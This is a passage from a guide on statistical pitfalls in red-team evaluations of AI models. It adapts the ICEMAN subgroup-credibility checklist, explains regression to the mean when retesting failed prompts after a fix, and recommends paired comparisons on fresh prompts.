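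| Changes to the plan | None |

The entry should include the stage-one count to explain why the team selected category A, but shouldn't present it as a second estimate. The headline "8% failure rate" would accurately describe 50 responses but overstate the category's failure rate by a factor of two.

### Judging someone else's claim

Medical researchers have a published checklist for subgroup claims. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, describe how they built it, and it is usually known as ICEMAN. They collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, reduced them with a panel of experts and revised the drafts after trying them on 17 users. The version for single trials has five core questions:

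1. Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a test for interaction suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did they test only a few possible subgroup variables, or allow for the number?
5. If the variable is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut points?

The user then rates the claim's overall credibility, from very low (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). Schandelmaier and colleagues give the p-value no more weight than the other questions, so a claim supported only by a very small p-value can still get a low rating.

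The manual *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020) illustrates each answer with real trials. In one early trial, aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women. The investigators hadn't predicted the difference, and later studies failed to reproduce it, but many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years.

Category A scores poorly on the first two questions because the team made no prediction about it and has no evidence from earlier models. It does well on the fourth because the team used a fixed list of 12 categories and corrected its tests. The fifth question would apply if the category were defined by a cutoff, such as prompts over a certain length.

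The answer to the third question depends on what the team claims. The uncorrected p-value against the 2% threshold is 0.0049, which would meet ICEMAN's strictest standard of 0.005. But an interaction test compares one subgroup with the others. Category A had 18 failures in 450 stage-two prompts, against 36 in 1,350 for the other three finalists, and the p-value for that difference is about 0.15. The evidence supports the claim that category A's failure rate is above the threshold, but not that A is the model's worst category.

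ICEMAN has its own limits. Schandelmaier and colleagues say that its p-value thresholds are arbitrary, and that it may leave out considerations that matter when an algorithm discovers the subgroups. They also doubt that anyone will have enough replication data to validate the ratings. It doesn't deal with judges or prompt writing either, so someone reading a red-team claim needs a longer list:

1. How many categories did the team search, including those it dropped, merged or invented along the way?
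2. What did the team fix beforehand, and is there a dated plan to show it?
3. Did fresh prompts from the same source confirm the result?
4. Which error rate did the team control, and how many tests did the correction cover?
5. How did the team check the judge? Reviewers should have read some unflagged responses as well as the flagged ones, in this category and not just overall.
6. Which data produced the headline rate? If they include the results that led to the selection, the report should explain how it corrected for that.
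7. How many independent prompts were there, allowing for shared templates?
8. Is the claim about a threshold, a ranking or the model as a whole? Each needs different evidence.

If the team can't answer the first three questions, it is safer to treat the category as a possible weak spot to test than as an established one, though a missing answer doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Retesting after a fix

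Suppose the developer retrains the model and wants to know whether it has improved on category A. Rerunning the 18 prompts that failed is the least informative test, because the developer may have trained the model on them. The model could then pass all 18 and still fail on similar prompts.

Rerunning only the 18 failed prompts can make a fix look effective even if it did nothing. Suppose 1% of the prompts in the category always fail and another 6% fail half the time, for an overall failure rate of 4%. About a quarter of the 18 failures would come from prompts that always fail, and about three-quarters from prompts that fail half the time. On a second run of the unchanged model, only about 11 of the 18 would fail again, and the other seven would look like successful repairs.

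This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme the next time. It also affects whole categories. If the developer had responded to category A's 8% failure rate in stage one with an ineffective fix, the measured rate would still have dropped to 4% in stage two, and the fix would have seemed to halve the problem.

Fresh prompts from the same source solve the first difficulty but only part of the second. The developer fixes a category because it passed the test, which requires at least 17 failures in 450 prompts. A category with a true failure rate of 3% reaches that count only about 20% of the time, and when it does, its observed rate averages 4.2%. If the fix did nothing, a second measurement would average 3%, so the rate would appear to fall by more than a quarter even though both measurements used fresh prompts.

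The developer can avoid this by discarding the old model's earlier results and running both models on the same new prompts, so that neither model's result was selected for being high. The comparison then depends on the prompts where only one model fails. Suppose the old model alone fails on 13 and the new model alone fails on two. If the fix had no effect, a split at least this favourable to the new model would occur only about 0.4% of the time. This method requires one more set of responses from the old model, plus the judge's time to grade them.

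A comparison with the old count is convincing only if the improvement is large. The old count was 18 failures in 450, so the new model would need eight or fewer in another 450 to show a significant reduction at the 5% level. A fix that halved the true failure rate to 2% would produce a count that low only about 45% of the time.

Even if the retest shows that the model improved, showing that its failure rate is now below 2% still requires three or fewer failures in 450 fresh prompts. The retest should also include fresh prompts from the other 11 categories, because retraining on one kind of request can change how the model responds to the rest.
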